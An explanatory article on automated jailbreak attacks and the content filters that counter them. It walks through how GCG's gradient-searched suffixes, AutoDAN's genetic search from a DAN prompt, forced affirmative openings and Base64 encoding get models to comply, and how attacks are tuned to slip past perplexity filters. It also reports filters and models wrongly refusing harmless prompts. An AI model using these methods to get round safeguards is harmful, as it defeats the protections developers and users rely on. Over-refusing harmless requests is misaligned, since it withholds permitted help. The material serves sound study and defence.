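# Automated jailbreak attacks and content filters: AutoDAN, persuasive adversarial prompts and the defences against them

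## What content filters do and what it takes to get past one

A language model is a program that continues text. Services such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their developers have trained to answer questions and carry out tasks. A model that can explain how a lock works can usually also explain how to break into a house, and the companies behind these services want it to give only the first answer. They use safety training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. They also install content filters, separate components that block or replace harmful text on its way into or out of the model. Many engineers call these filters guardrails.

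A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to give an answer its developer meant it to refuse. People wrote the earliest ones by hand. Since 2023, researchers have also built automated attacks, which are programs that generate, score and improve jailbreak prompts. Some of these succeeded with most of the requests the researchers tried. Many of the experiments tested the model alone, but commercial services combine the model with filters, so a published success rate can differ greatly from the risk to a deployed system.

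In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the hostile text comes from a document or web page that the model processes for someone other than the attacker. Usage varies. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) follow the security organisation OWASP in treating jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, and they call an attack "direct" only when the user submits the malicious prompt.

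### The layers of a deployed system

During safety training, a developer shows the model many harmful requests and adjusts it until it is likely to refuse them. This training doesn't add a fixed rule against any topic, so an unusual wording can still draw out an answer that a plain request would not. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of the safeguards it built before releasing its Astra model, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

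An input filter checks the user's prompt before the model receives it, so it can judge only the request. If the filter flags the prompt, the service returns a stock refusal without running the model, which also saves computing power. Some filters use crude checks, such as a list of words or a measure of how improbable the text looks (perplexity). Others use a guard model, a second language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe.

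An output filter checks the model's answer before the user receives it. Suppose a service forbids chocolate cake recipes. A request that never names the cake may get past the input filter, but a useful answer still has to list flour, cocoa and an oven temperature, and the output filter can catch those. Some answers look innocent out of context, so many output filters check the answer together with the prompt that produced it.

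Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes a two-stage guard against cyber misuse. A probe, which is a small classifier, screens all traffic using the model's activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes text). It passes whatever it flags to a separate language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Most harmless traffic therefore never reaches the second check. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, allows for such designs by grouping guardrails according to whether they act before, during or after the model's processing. It also sorts them by how much text they check at once: single words or word fragments, a whole prompt or answer, or an entire conversation.

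The outermost layer monitors accounts across many messages, often after the fact. OpenAI lists "offline detection and threat disruption" beside refusals and classifiers. For accounts it rates as higher risk, it also has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests and includes more context in its monitoring. Anthropic names threat intelligence, a bug bounty programme and rapid responses to new jailbreaks among its protections against chemical and biological misuse. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes one monitoring technique, in which a language model summarises records of use and then summarises the summaries. Such monitoring may come too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it limits how often an attacker can try, and automated attacks need many tries.

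Companies can also loosen the filters for people they trust. Anthropic runs a verification programme that lifts some of its blocks on cybersecurity requests for security researchers, so a prompt that is blocked on one account can work on another without a jailbreak.

### The condition for success

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the system as a formula:

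Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

The formula reads from the inside out, starting with the prompt P. The input filter returns P unchanged if it classifies P as safe, and otherwise returns an empty symbol or a fixed refusal. The language model (LLM) answers whatever it receives, and the output filter checks that answer in the same way. An attack with a harmful goal G succeeds only if neither filter flags the text it checks and the text that reaches the user fulfils G. Researchers usually use a judge model, a language model that labels answers as harmful or not, to decide whether the text fulfils G.

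To succeed, an attack must also get a harmful answer from the model. A prompt disguised heavily enough to pass both filters may also confuse the model, which then gives a vague or useless answer. The attacker needs wording that is plain enough for the model to understand but innocent enough to pass the filters. In tests by Xin and colleagues, some of the more advanced attacks escaped detection but produced fewer harmful answers.

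### How researchers measure attacks and filters

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. It means little without the number of attempts. Language models generate text partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed on the next try. Some researchers average over all tries, while others count a request as broken if any try works. This choice can affect the rate more than the attack does. Luo and Han sent 100 undisguised harmful requests to Vicuna, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. With 5 tries per request, 58 of the 100 produced a harmful answer at least once. That count rose to 83 with 15 tries, 94 with 36 and 98 with 80. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the counts with the same numbers of tries were 7, 7, 8 and 11.

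A filter's pass rate is the share of attack cases it fails to flag, whether or not the model's answer was harmful. It can be higher or lower than the attack success rate. Xin and colleagues ran AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts, against Llama-2-7B, which often refuses. The model alone gave harmful answers in 17% of cases, while OpenAI's moderation filter passed 57%. In at least 40% of cases, then, the filter passed an exchange in which the model's answer was harmless. Against Mistral-7B, which refuses much less, AutoDAN succeeded in 98% of cases and the same filter passed 37%. Nearly all of the passed cases therefore contained harmful answers, and the attack succeeded against the model and filter together in 35% to 37% of cases.

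A filter that flags every message has a pass rate of zero but is useless, so a study also needs to measure the false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that a filter wrongly flags. Xin and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved. Meta's guard model Prompt Guard had some of the lowest pass rates in the study, but it flagged all of the harmless prompts. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 6% of them.

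Wrongly flagging even a few per cent of harmless messages is a serious problem, since most people ask for nothing harmful. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful messages but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The filter stops 95 harmful messages and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 98% of the messages it flags are harmless.

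Attacks also differ in the access they require. White-box access covers the model's internals, including its weights and the gradients that show how a small change in the prompt would alter the output. Anyone who downloads an open model has this. Black-box access means sending prompts and receiving replies, which is all customers of a closed service can do. Access can differ between parts of one system. If a company puts a freely published guard model around a closed chatbot, attackers have white-box access to the filter and black-box access to the chatbot.

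Transfer means that a prompt developed on one model also works against another. It lets an attacker do the heavy computation on an open model and then try the prompt on a closed one, but transferred prompts often work poorly. In Luo and Han's tests, which allowed up to 15 tries per request, prompts from GCG, a well-known gradient-based attack, succeeded on all 100 requests against Vicuna, 15 against GPT-4o and 2 against Claude Sonnet 4. The same requests succeeded 5 times against Claude when sent without any attack.

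A universal jailbreak is one attack that works for most of the harmful requests in a domain. Developers fear these most, because an attacker only has to find one to ask the long series of questions that a serious project would require. OpenAI reports that for GPT-5.6 it extended its filters to cover more of the universal jailbreaks found through automated red teaming (red teaming is attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses).

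### One hundred attack prompts

In a hypothetical example of the effect of the layers, an attacker sends 100 prompts, each making a different harmful request, to a service with both filters.

| Stage | Prompts still in play | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sends the prompts | 100 | – |
| Input filter | 40 | 60 blocked |
| Model | 20 | 20 refused |
| Output filter | 5 | 15 blocked |

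The end-to-end attack success rate is 5%. Without the two filters, the model would still comply with the same 20 prompts, but it would also receive the 60 that the input filter had blocked. If it complied with half of those, as it did with the 40 that got through, the total would be 50, ten times the figure for the whole system. The true total could be anywhere from 20, if the model refused all 60, to 80, if it complied with all of them.

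The pass rate is 25%, because the filters let through the 5 harmful answers and also the 20 exchanges in which the model refused, assuming that the output filter does not flag refusals. The same experiment has therefore produced figures of 50%, 25% and 5%, and a paper could report any of the three as a measure of how well the attack works.

The 5% chance of success applies to a single try per request. With ten independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real tries are not independent, so the true figure may differ. The calculation should also account for monitoring, because an account that sets off 75 filter blocks in its first 100 messages is easy to identify.

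Bare-model figures are the right ones for an open model, because whoever downloads it decides whether to run a filter. They are also useful to developers, who switch off their own filters to learn what a model can do, as Anthropic did when it tested how well Claude Opus 5 writes software exploits.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested 100 harmful requests on the Vicuna model in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. Without safeguards, the model gave harmful answers to 7% of the plain requests. An evolutionary search in the style of AutoDAN raised that rate to 74%. Adding an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checked both prompts and answers cut it to 3%, even though the search could test its candidates against the guard as it ran. Each of five other safeguards, used alone, left the rate near 74%. How well a filter works depends on the attack, though. When a language model rewrote the prompts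 instead, with a thirtieth of the search budget, the rate with the guard model in place was 19%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also explain why nobody can work out a layered system's success rate by measuring each layer separately and multiplying. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attack prompts that two filters let through, and ρ the correlation between their failures. If both filters check the same text, the share that gets past both is

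p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two filters that each miss 20% of attacks will together miss 4% if their failures are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). At ρ = 0.5 they miss 12%, and at ρ = 1 they still miss 20%, so the second filter adds nothing. We should expect some correlation because some requests are easier to get answered than others, regardless of the defence. In these experiments, the choice of request accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt got through. This calculation also leaves out attackers who tune prompts against the whole stack. The measured success rate against the whole stack was higher than the rate calculated from separate tests wherever the experiment could distinguish the two.

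Adding layers also blocks more harmless prompts, since any one layer can reject a prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack of seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% they expected from measuring each safeguard separately. Luo and Han used a more selective combination, with two guard models before the model and two after it. This cut the success of five attacks by an average of 92% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It wrongly rejected only 8.0% and 7.2% of 250 borderline but harmless prompts, none of which the two models had refused on their own. Luo and Han chose the five attacks for their success against undefended models, so the test does not cover an attacker who tries to defeat the filters themselves.

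## Handwritten jailbreaks, gradient search and the perplexity filter, 2022 to September 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users soon began sharing jailbreaks for it. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Users told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN who had no rules, and repeated in several ways that DAN could ignore OpenAI's policies. In some versions, DAN started with points and lost some for each refusal. The user then asked DAN the forbidden question.

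*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. DAN and its close variants were the earliest and most widespread family. The first copy in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, and the family stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching its models. Most people who posted jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 632 did so only once.

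Shen and colleagues tested these prompts on six models, using 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, 69% on average with one and 99.8% with the most effective one. The 41% figure is high partly because the categories included legal advice and political lobbying, and the model often answered those questions without a jailbreak.

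The filters of the time had little effect. OpenAI's moderation filter lowered the average attack success rate by 9 percentage points, and two other filters lowered it by 3 and 2. Most of the jailbreak prompts resembled harmless requests for games and stories, which made them hard to detect by their meaning. Patching the model worked better. Against the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, 71% of the prompts had success rates below 10%. But when Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate of those prompts rose from 48% to 86%.

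### Two explanations of why safety training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for these failures, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can set these aims against each other. DAN does this by giving many instructions on how to play the character and asking for answers that begin with the character's name. Wei and colleagues isolated the effect of the opening in a simpler attack, which asks the model to start its answer with a cheerful sentence of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. The model is then unlikely to refuse, because text that begins with enthusiastic agreement seldom continues with a refusal.

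They tested this attack on GPT-4 with 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 22% of them, compared with 3% when the prompts were unchanged. When the researchers replaced the cheerful opening with "Hello!", the rate fell to 6%. The content of the opening therefore mattered, and the first successful automated attacks used this.

Mismatched generalisation arises because a model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, but its safety training probably included few or no harmful requests in that form. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful prompts when Wei and colleagues encoded them and asked for encoded answers. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, because it couldn't follow the encoded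 instructions. GPT-4's greater capability had created a new vulnerability, which is one reason Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would be safer by default.

Combining several techniques worked best, and one combination succeeded on 94% of the prompts with GPT-4. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them. It even refused a harmless request under those attacks. Yet for each of the 32 prompts, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded against Claude v1.3, and the same was true of GPT-4.

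Mismatched generalisation also affects filters. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request or answer written in it. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which would make it hard for companies to keep their filters small and cheap.

The evidence for both explanations is indirect, because Wei and colleagues could not examine how the closed models they tested were trained. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes them as a prominent hypothesis. Researchers continue to use both explanations, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports experiments designed to test the second.

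### GCG: the jailbreak as an optimisation problem

People had written most of these attacks by hand. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, replaced the writer with a search program called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, a string of tokens chosen to make the model comply. (Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols in which a language model processes text.)

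The program needs a number to improve. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model's answer begins with an affirmative opening that repeats the request. For a service that forbids chocolate cake recipes, the opening might be "Sure, here is a recipe for chocolate cake". The program tries to lower this loss:

loss = −log P(affirmative opening | prompt)

P is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given all the text before it. If the model gives the whole opening a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9, and it falls to 0.7 if a better suffix raises that probability to 0.5.

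The loss covers only the opening of the response because a forbidden request has many possible answers, and requiring one exact text would tie the suffix to one request. Once the model has begun to agree, it usually goes on to answer, as in the attack with the cheerful sentence. The opening has to repeat the request because a suffix could otherwise succeed by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke, which would also make "Sure" a likely first word.

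Lowering the loss is harder with text than with images, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly darker but has to swap a token for another one. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a suffix of ten, there are about 300,000 possible single swaps at every step, far too many to try. GCG therefore computes the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each swap would help. The estimate is rough, because gradients describe small changes and a swap is a large one, so GCG uses it only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps, keeps the one that gives the lowest loss and starts again.

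To make a universal suffix, the program adds up the losses for many requests, and it can also add them up across several models. The search requires white-box access to the models it uses.

The resulting suffix is usually gibberish. The loss contains no term for readability, so a scrap of code or half a foreign word is as good as an English word if it raises the probability of the opening as much. Very few of the possible token sequences are sentences, and the search does not favour them. Some suffixes still contain traces of meaning. Zou and colleagues found one with a garbled phrase that resembled an instruction to start with "Sure".

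Zou and colleagues also built AdvBench, a set of test requests that many later researchers have used. It contains 500 harmful strings that an attack must get the model to reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. An attack on a behaviour succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. They used GCG to develop one suffix on 25 of the behaviours and tested it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that chooses one position in the suffix before looking for a replacement token, matched GCG on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama.

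### Transfer to closed models

GCG attracted attention because its suffixes also worked on models whose internals the researchers had never seen. The white-box results alone would have worried few companies, since anyone with that access to an open model can also retrain it to remove its refusals. The researchers developed suffixes on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then appended them to requests for 388 AdvBench behaviours and sent these to commercial models.

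| Model | Plain request | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of the four suffixes worked. For Google's PaLM-2, the researchers also checked eight answers per prompt. Even so, Zou and colleagues say nobody had previously shown that automatically generated universal jailbreaks transfer reliably across such a range of models.

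Zou and colleagues suggested a less alarming explanation for part of the result. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it in effect a partial copy of GPT-3.5, the model on which the attack worked best. Attacks on image classifiers also transfer better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. A content filter may also have affected the results, since Claude's chat interface, though not its programming interface, seemed to block some prompts before they reached the model. Zou and colleagues doubted that such filters would help much, because attackers had beaten every similar detector for images.

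### The perplexity filter

Gibberish suffixes have an obvious weakness, which is that they don't look like anything a person would write. A defender can measure this with perplexity. For a text of n tokens, the formula is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p)

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If every token has a probability of 0.001, it is 1,000. A perplexity filter computes this number for each incoming prompt and blocks the prompt if the number exceeds a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small open model, to measure prompts with GCG-style suffixes. The suffixes gave the prompts extremely high perplexity, but ordinary prompts varied so much that a simple threshold also produced false positives.

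A filter that averages perplexity over the whole prompt can miss a gibberish suffix. Suppose 80 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, come before 20 gibberish tokens, each with a probability of 0.001. The whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 25. A windowed filter measures short stretches of text separately, so here it would find stretches with a perplexity of 1,000.

In September 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, by Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, tested both kinds of filter against GCG on five open models. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so all of those requests passed. In one test 1% of GCG prompts passed, and in the rest none did. Perplexity measures how odd a text is, so the filter gives no protection against a harmful request in ordinary English.

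On a standard set of everyday instructions, the whole-prompt perplexity filter wrongly flagged 6% of harmless prompts on average, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. The rate depended on the model that computed the perplexity, and with Guanaco the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues considered these error rates too high for a filter that simply blocks what it flags. They thought perplexity filtering could still be useful for sending suspicious prompts to other checks, or for identifying malicious users.

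They also tried an adaptive attack that added perplexity to the loss, so that the search had to find a suffix that was both effective and fluent. GCG couldn't do both. When perplexity was weighted heavily enough to get nearly all prompts past the whole-prompt filter, only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack worked about as well as no attack. The attack did better with shorter suffixes, and one variant succeeded on an average of 52% of requests and passed the windowed filter in 32% of cases.

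### Paraphrasing and retokenising

Another defence is to alter a suspicious prompt before the model receives it. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt, which usually removed the suffix and kept the request. GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 5% against Vicuna, the same as for requests without a suffix, and from 96% to 33% against Guanaco, close to the rate for plain requests. The model still has to refuse the paraphrased request, so the defence helped less with Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix. Paraphrasing lowered GCG's success rate against it only from 96% to 88%.

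Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to harmless prompts by 10% to 15%, partly because ChatGPT sometimes answered a prompt instead of rewording it. The defence is also vulnerable to attackers with white-box access to the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues showed that GCG could find a text that made a paraphrasing model output a chosen gibberish string word for word.

Retokenising, a milder change, leaves the characters of the prompt alone but splits them into smaller tokens, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". A suffix that depends on an exact sequence of tokens may then stop working, while ordinary text keeps its meaning. Retokenising lowered GCG's success rate to 52% for both Vicuna and Guanaco but did not lower it for Falcon. It also made Vicuna comply with 11% of harmful requests that had no suffix, up from 6%. This was probably due to mismatched generalisation, meaning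 that Vicuna had learned to refuse requests in their usual tokens and did so less reliably when the same words were split differently. Answers to harmless prompts also got somewhat worse.

Jain and colleagues also tried to train a model to resist attacks. Producing a single GCG suffix could take hours on several graphics processors, so they couldn't make enough for training and instead used jailbreak attempts written by people. The trained models still complied with 95% or 96% of requests with a GCG suffix.

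### Gibberish suffixes since 2023

By September 2023, automated jailbreaks seemed reliably detectable. Programs could produce jailbreaks faster than people could write them, but the results were unreadable, unlike handwritten ones, and a simple perplexity calculation could detect them. Jain and colleagues cautioned that this depended on the weakness of existing search methods, which might or might not last.

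The perplexity filter's advantage lasted about a month, until the first readable prompts from AutoDAN. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) observes that low perplexity became in effect a requirement for new attacks, because defenders now had perplexity filters. Suffix attacks adapted as well. In experiments in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), a perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary adversarial suffixes from natural prompts, but an adaptive attack produced inputs with lower perplexity than the natural prompts.

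Perplexity filters still work on the attacks they were built for. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested one against hostile text in retrieved emails and found that it did extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish but poorly against one that produces readable text. The paper also warns of false positives on code, web addresses and mathematics, because language models assign them low probability. The detector in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) instead tracks how uncertain the model is about each next token and raises an alarm when the uncertainty keeps drifting upwards. An isolated spike, such as an unusual name might cause, has no lasting effect.

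Against newer models, gibberish suffixes have had mixed results. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on three open models and used GPT-4o as the judge model. The attack succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% with Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The Qwen figure would have been 93.3% if every answer without a stock refusal phrase had counted as a success. With GPT-OSS-20B, the attack succeeded more often on requests for harmful code, at 12.3%. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline across the three models to model size, but the models also come from different developers with different safety training. The search also had a small computing budget, so a longer one might have succeeded more often.

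Universal suffixes fared worse in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026). On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the attack scored 0.28 with Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.05 and 0.03 with two larger Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen models did comply, but they wrote about unrelated subjects such as fitness tips and Marvel characters. Zou and colleagues had tried to prevent this failure by making the opening of the response repeat the request. Luo and Han's low counts for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that transfer to closed models has also weakened.

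GCG remains effective against many open models that run without filters. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a GCG success rate of 64.7% across 13 models, with eight attempts per request. GCG's suffixes had a median perplexity of about 29,900, compared with 23 for the paper's own fluent suffixes, so a perplexity filter stops most of them. An output filter also works well, because the suffix doesn't disguise the model's answer. GCG's success rate fell to 8.5% when Meta's Llama Guard 3 checked the answers.

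## AutoDAN: readable attack prompts from evolutionary search, October 2023

In October 2023, two research groups published automated attacks that write readable prompts, which a perplexity filter is unlikely to block. Both groups named their attack AutoDAN, after the handwritten DAN jailbreak, and wanted it to be as readable as DAN and as automatic as GCG, the gradient search from July 2023. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, start with a handwritten jailbreak and improve it with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in a separate paper also called *AutoDAN*, use gradients to write a readable suffix from scratch, one token at a time.

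### How the genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm scores each candidate solution in a population, combines the better ones into new candidates and repeats. In the attack by Liu and colleagues, the candidates are jailbreak prompts, long pieces of text that accompany the harmful request. The request stays the same throughout.

All the first candidates come from one prototype, a handwritten DAN prompt. GPT-4 rewrites it many times, changing the words and sentence structure but keeping the meaning. The rewrites have to stay close to the prototype, because it is known to work at least sometimes and most other texts would not work at all. They also have to differ enough from one another, or the search would have nothing to combine and would settle on the first fairly good prompt it found.

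The program then gives each prompt a fitness score, which is the negative of GCG's loss:

fitness = log P(affirmative opening | prompt)

A prompt is fitter if it makes the target model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The program computes this fitness score without a gradient, by running the model on the prompt and reading off the probability of that opening.

The fittest few prompts go into the next round unchanged, so the best score never gets worse. To fill the remaining places, the program picks parents at random, with fitter prompts more likely to be picked. It uses the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

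chance of picking prompt i = exp(fitness of i) / Σ exp(fitness)

The sum runs over all the prompts in the draw. Suppose again that a service forbids chocolate cake recipes, and that three prompts each wrap the request in a different setting: a letter from a retired baker, a school play and a quiz about puddings.

| Prompt | Loss | Fitness | exp(fitness) | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
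| Letter | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.368 | 51% |
| Play | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.223 | 31% |
| Quiz | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.135 | 19% |

(The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) Since the fitness is the logarithm of a probability, exp(fitness) is that probability. The letter makes the model agree 37% of the time and the quiz 14%, so the letter is 2.7 times as likely to become a parent. The quiz still has a fair chance, which is useful because a weak prompt may contain a sentence that would improve a stronger one. A fourth prompt with a loss of 5 would have a chance of less than 1%.

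Next, the program cuts pairs of parent prompts at several points between sentences and swaps the pieces. A child of the letter and the play might open with the baker's greeting and end with stage directions. Every sentence stays intact, but the whole may become less coherent. GPT-4 also occasionally rewrites a child, which serves as mutation.

Exchanging sentences mostly rearranges what the population already contains. In one run that Liu and colleagues plotted, a simple version of the attack that relied on exchange and rewriting soon stopped improving. Their full version also searches for better words. It scores each word, except very common words and proper nouns, by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it. If "baker" appears in the letter and the play, its average is −1.25, while "cook", which appears only in the quiz, gets −2.0. The program then averages each score with the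 word's score from the previous round, so one lucky round has less influence. If "baker" had −1.75 before, it now has −1.5. High-scoring words tend to replace their near-synonyms in other prompts, so "cook" in the quiz may be changed to "baker".

These word scores are crude because a word can score well by appearing in a successful prompt, even if it contributes nothing to that success. The next round of fitness scores corrects some of these mistakes, since a prompt that gets worse after a word swap is less likely to become a parent.

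The search stops when the model's answer contains no stock refusal phrase, or after a fixed number of rounds. It then returns the fittest prompt.

AutoDAN's prompts are readable because the program starts from a person's writing and changes it only by moving whole sentences, swapping words for near-synonyms and having GPT-4 rewrite passages. The fitness score does not reward readable text. The search stays close to the original DAN prompt, whereas GCG can reach almost any sequence of tokens.

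### Results on open models

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on three open models, Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B and Llama-2-7B. They ran a separate search for each of the 520 harmful behaviours in their version of AdvBench. They gave Llama-2 no system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

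| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B | Perplexity of the Vicuna prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten DAN | 34% | 36% | 2% | 23 |
| GCG | 97% | 98% | 45% | 1,532 |
| AutoDAN, simple version | 97% | 98% | 56% | 37 |
| AutoDAN, full version | 98% | 98% | 61% | 46 |

Every automated attack succeeded almost every time on Vicuna and Guanaco, so success rates on those two models are of little use for judging which attack is stronger. The attacks differed much more in perplexity. AutoDAN's prompts had somewhat higher perplexity than the handwritten DAN prompt, partly because of the word swaps, but far lower perplexity than GCG's.

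Llama-2 was the only model on which the attacks had clearly different success rates, and the comparison with GCG there is less reliable than it looks. GCG scored 45%, but Zou and colleagues had reported 84% on the same model with a single universal suffix. Zhu and colleagues point out that Zou's group had kept Llama-2's default system prompt, which should have made the attack harder. The tests differed in other ways too, but the 45% figure may understate what GCG could do.

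AutoDAN's success against Llama-2 also depends on the system prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their genetic algorithm performs poorly when Llama-2 has a robust one. They compare this to the vanishing gradient problem in training neural networks, where the signal that guides each improvement becomes too weak to use. The 61% therefore applies to an unusually exposed Llama-2, since companies normally give the models they deploy a system prompt.

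Counting refusal phrases is also a rough way to score answers. An answer can avoid every phrase on the list and still be off the subject, or it can give full instructions but count as a refusal because it adds that they are illegal. So Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge whether each answer addressed the request. By this measure, full AutoDAN succeeded on 92% of requests with Vicuna, 94% with Guanaco and 66% with Llama-2, compared with 88%, 98% and 43% for GCG. The simple version of AutoDAN beat the full one on Vicuna and Guanaco, so the search for better words helped only on Llama-2, the most resistant model.

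To check the scoring, five people judged 50 of Llama-2's answers to GCG prompts, and by majority vote they counted 7 as successes. The refusal list also counted 7, but only by coincidence, because it differed from the majority on 12 answers and the two sets of successes had just one answer in common. GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority on 45 answers. It counted 12 successes, including all 7 of the majority's and 5 that the majority had rejected. The sample is small and covers only GCG, but it suggests that the GPT-4 figures may be too high.

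### How much the human prototype contributes

Liu and colleagues measured how much each part of the method helped by adding the parts one at a time to a bare version. The bare version started from a plain instruction to answer every question, about as long as the DAN prompt, and varied it by substituting synonyms. It succeeded on 27% of requests with Llama-2. Starting from the DAN prompt instead raised the rate to 42%, adding GPT-4's rewriting raised it to 56%, and adding the word scores raised it to 61%.

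Neither the bare version nor the version with DAN reached GCG's 45%, so AutoDAN's lead over GCG on Llama-2 depended on combining a jailbreak that people had already refined with a capable language model to rewrite it. The DAN prompt alone succeeded against Llama-2 only 2% of the time. In a smaller test on 100 requests, the simple version of AutoDAN succeeded on 51% when GPT-4 produced the first population and on 33% when the program made it by swapping words for dictionary synonyms.

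These additions also saved time by helping the search succeed, and therefore stop, sooner. The full version took about 12 minutes per request on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 14 for the bare version and 15 for GCG. At that rate, attacking all 520 requests would take just over four days on the same processor. Liu and colleagues list the computing time among the method's limitations.

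### Transfer to other models and requests

AutoDAN's prompts transferred to other models much better than GCG's suffixes. Prompts developed on Vicuna succeeded against Guanaco on 71% of requests, compared with 12% for GCG, and those developed on Llama-2 succeeded against Vicuna on 73%, compared with 14%. But prompts developed on the two weaker models succeeded against Llama-2 only 6% of the time, although GCG's success rate was even lower.

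Liu and colleagues suggest that GCG overfits, meaning that its suffixes exploit peculiarities of the one model whose gradients it follows. A readable prompt has to work through its meaning, which other models also understand. But the two methods also have different starting points. The unmodified DAN prompt already succeeded on about a third of requests with Vicuna and Guanaco, so AutoDAN began with an advantage over GCG on both models.

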